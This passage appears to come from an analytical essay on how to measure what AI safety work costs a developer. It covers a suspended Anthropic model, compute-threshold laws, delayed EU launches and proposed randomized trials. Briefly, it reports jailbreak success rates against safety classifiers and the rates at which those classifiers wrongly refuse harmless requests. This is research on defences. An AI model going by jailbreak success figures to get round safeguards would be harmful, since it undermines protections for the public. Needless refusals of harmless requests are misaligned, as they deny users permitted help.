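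Most customers had little reason to leave, since Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that Fable 5 made up only 11.4 percent of business spending on Anthropic's models in July, and attributes the low share to the model's price, which was roughly twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison (2026) collected in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The midpoint is $56 billion, or $2.8 billion for 18 days. If 11.4 percent of that would have come from Fable 5, the suspension put roughly $315 million in sales at risk, less than 3 percent of the quarter's revenue. The real loss was probably smaller, because many customers would have used Opus 4.8 instead, but it could have been larger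 if demand in the launch weeks would have been unusually high.

Company-wide revenue shows no damage. Anthropic had projected $10.9 billion for the second quarter, up from $4.8 billion in the first, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and it took in more than $11.5 billion. Companies often set projections they expect to beat, so this doesn't show that the suspension did no harm. The number of paying businesses can also stay high while revenue falls, because 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the February order and the designation might lead to "material revenue losses" but gave no figure (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

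Growth did slow in the third quarter, to about 45 percent. Mowshowitz lists several reasons, including unpopular models, competition from Astra and how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data. The last is a safeguard, because Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers". The retention rule outlasted the suspension and may well have lost the company more sales, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other reasons.

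Forecasts can also measure a shock. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares one forecaster's predictions from before and after the order. Predicted annualised revenue for May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the predicted chance of Anthropic listing its shares by 21 May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 percent, and the pessimistic estimate of its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The forecaster thought more than half of this damage disappeared once the government lifted the order. So the order mainly added political risk, which another developer making the same safety effort might never face.

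### Laws that start at a threshold

Several laws apply only to the largest developers, so their thresholds look suitable for a regression discontinuity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its developer must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar criteria, and Illinois will require outside audits of large developers from 2028.

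These cut-offs depend on compute, which is a confounder, and on revenue, which is one measure of the lead, so a simple comparison of developers above and below them would still be confounded. If ten times as much compute adds 10 points of capability, as in the earlier example, compute alone should put a model trained with 10²⁶ operations 10 points ahead of one trained with 10²⁵. The problem is smaller near the cut-off. Models trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations should differ by only 10 × log₁₀(1.1/0.9) = 0.9 points, and a researcher with enough models could estimate how capability rises with compute and subtract that difference.

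But hardly any models fall near the compute threshold. A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year goes from half the threshold to twice it in one year, so it probably releases only one or two major models in that range. The strongest developers passed both the compute and revenue cut-offs long ago. Google, Meta and Alibaba would exceed $500 million even if their AI earned nothing, because California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies. Developers can also avoid the European rules by stopping training at 0.99 × 10²⁵ operations, and those that do are probably the ones that find safety work most burdensome.

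The laws may also change little at the leading developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before California required one. Most of the laws apply to any company that offers its models in the jurisdiction, so there is no unaffected frontier developer of similar size to use as a comparison.

New York and Illinois could still produce useful evidence by inspecting developers in random order, which their laws don't require. California has done this with workplace safety inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms that the state had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms, with no sign of lower sales or employment. These firms were in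 high-hazard industries, not AI, but they too might have said that safety rules would set them back, and random selection made it possible to test that claim.

### Launch dates and chip controls

Developers sometimes launch a product later in the European Union than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. OpenAI launched its video tool Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU the following February. A researcher could take the difference between the number of customers a product gained in each region and subtract the same difference for a rival that launched everywhere at once.

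Comparing one company's launches in Europe and the United States holds its compute and staff constant. But the company builds its model once, so its capability lead is the same in both regions. The comparison can therefore measure customers lost through a late launch, but even with better data it can't measure research lost through safety work. Many of the delays also had more to do with privacy and competition law than with testing models for dangerous abilities.

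The Fable 5 order would have allowed a better version of this comparison if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Americans would have kept the model while foreigners lost it on the same evening, and researchers could have compared businesses in Detroit with businesses in Toronto. Because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, there was no comparison group.

American chip controls are a large outside shock to a developer's compute. If a researcher could separate their effect from everything else that differs between China and the United States, they would provide an estimate of β, the effect of compute. They can't provide an estimate of τ, the effect of safety effort, because they don't require a Chinese company to test its models more or less. If a shortage of chips leads a company to cut its safety work, the shortage hurts its lead at the same time as the cut changes it,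 so the two effects can't be separated.

### The same model with and without a safeguard

A developer can run the same model with a safeguard on and off and compare the results. This passes all three tests, because the developer controls the change and nothing else differs. Anthropic has published such figures for its classifiers, which block help with weapons.

| | *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) | *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) |
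|---|---|---|
| Extra computing to run the model | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused because of the safeguard | 0.38% | 0.05% |

In the 2025 test, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The later version uses less computing because a lightweight check screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more demanding classifier. Refusals of harmless requests fell from about 1 in 260 to 1 in 2,000.

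How much this could slow research depends on where the extra compute comes from. Suppose a developer uses half of its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, and takes all the extra compute from the half it uses for research. With the 2025 classifiers, research would shrink from 50 to 38 percent of total compute. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, it would fall by 13 percent, a loss of about a month and a half of progress a year. With the 2026 classifiers, the loss would be less than two days a year.

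Both figures are high estimates, because a developer can raise prices or run classifiers only on its strongest models. Still, the same safeguard became more than twenty times cheaper to run within about a year, so a 2025 estimate of the cost of caution could be badly wrong by 2027.

Safety measures can also change benchmark scores. A classifier doesn't alter the model, so it lowers a score only by blocking some of the questions. Safety training changes the model and can lower scores more. In 2022, OpenAI found that training with human feedback lowered scores on some reading and translation tests, and that mixing in some of the original training removed most of the loss. *Safety Tax* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models became less accurate at reasoning after they were trained to refuse harmful requests. The drop was much larger when the training data consisted of blunt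 refusals than when it included reasoning.

Results like these depend on how skilfully the developer does the work, and they leave out most of what determines a lead. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards against hacking by moving staff from other teams. A test with the classifier on and off would measure the computing it used and the requests it refused. It would not measure what those people would otherwise have built, any launch delay, or any customers who chose Anthropic because of its safeguards.

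### A study developers could run

The missing parts are the delay to later models and customers' reactions. Developers could measure both without reducing anyone's protection by randomly assigning extra safeguards on top of those they already consider sufficient.

After each of Anthropic's frontier training runs, an outside body could draw lots, with even odds, to decide whether to add 14 days to the 14 that the company already plans to wait before using a new model for research. Other developers could randomly extend their pre-release tests in the same way.

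The main outcome should be the developer's internal capability on a fixed date, such as six months later, because public scores would not reveal such a short delay. If the extra wait set a developer back two weeks, the two groups would differ by 0.54 points on Epoch AI's index. If internal scores otherwise varied by about 0.5 points, roughly 14 reviews in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Four developers could supply these 28 reviews with seven each. If researchers found other useful work during the wait and lost only one week, the study would need about four times as many reviews.

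A developer also reviews several models in a row, so a long wait for one model can affect the next. Analysts would have to count the total extra days added to each model's development instead of treating each review as independent. Rivals should learn the result of each draw only later, because they might speed up if they knew a competitor had to wait.

**Staggered safeguards.** A developer could introduce a stricter classifier for a random tenth of its business customers, then half, then all of them, a month apart. It should randomise by organisation, because colleagues share accounts and complaints. Anthropic already had a suitable setting to vary with Fable 5, for which it greatly widened the margin of harmless requests that its classifiers block. The test would compare two margins that Anthropic considers safe.

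This study needs many customers. If 3 percent of organisations normally cancel each month, detecting a rise to 4 percent takes about 5,300 organisations in each group, and detecting a rise to 3.3 percent takes about 53,000. Since a few businesses provide most of the revenue, the developer would also have to randomly assign its largest customers separately and record how much they spend as well as whether they cancel.

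For outsiders to check the results, developers would have to give an independent evaluator:

- the record of each lottery, and any case in which the company did not follow it;
- scores of their internal models on the same private tests, at fixed dates;
- monthly compute for research, safety work and customers, with a common definition of each;
- staff hours on safeguards, including people borrowed from other teams;
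- cancellations, spending and wrongful refusals for each group of customers;
- the dates on which they planned to train and release each model, recorded in advance.

The evaluator could publish percentages and differences without revealing the raw figures. The planned dates matter as much as the lotteries, because they show how far a training run or release slipped.

The study would still miss effects that work through a company's general reputation, such as easier hiring, because a company can't be known as careful to only half of its job applicants. Amodei's argument that caution attracts talent would need separate evidence, perhaps from asking applicants to choose between job offers with randomly varied pay, compute and safety commitments.

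### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Changes safety effort? | Unrelated to the lead? | No other route to the lead? | What it can price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | No, safety effort came first | Partly | No | Refusing a customer, plus the government's reaction |
| Fable 5 suspension | Yes, for about 18 days | No | No | Withdrawing a finished model at the government's order |
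| Legal thresholds | Probably little | No, compute and revenue set them | Mostly | Nothing yet, unless states inspect in random order |
| Late EU launches | Sometimes | Partly | Partly | Customers lost by launching late in one region |
| Chip controls | Not directly | Partly | No | The effect of compute |
| Same model with and without a safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Computing, wrongful refusals and benchmark scores |
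| Random review lengths | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rivals don't learn the draw | Delay to later models |
| Staggered safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sales lost because of a safeguard |
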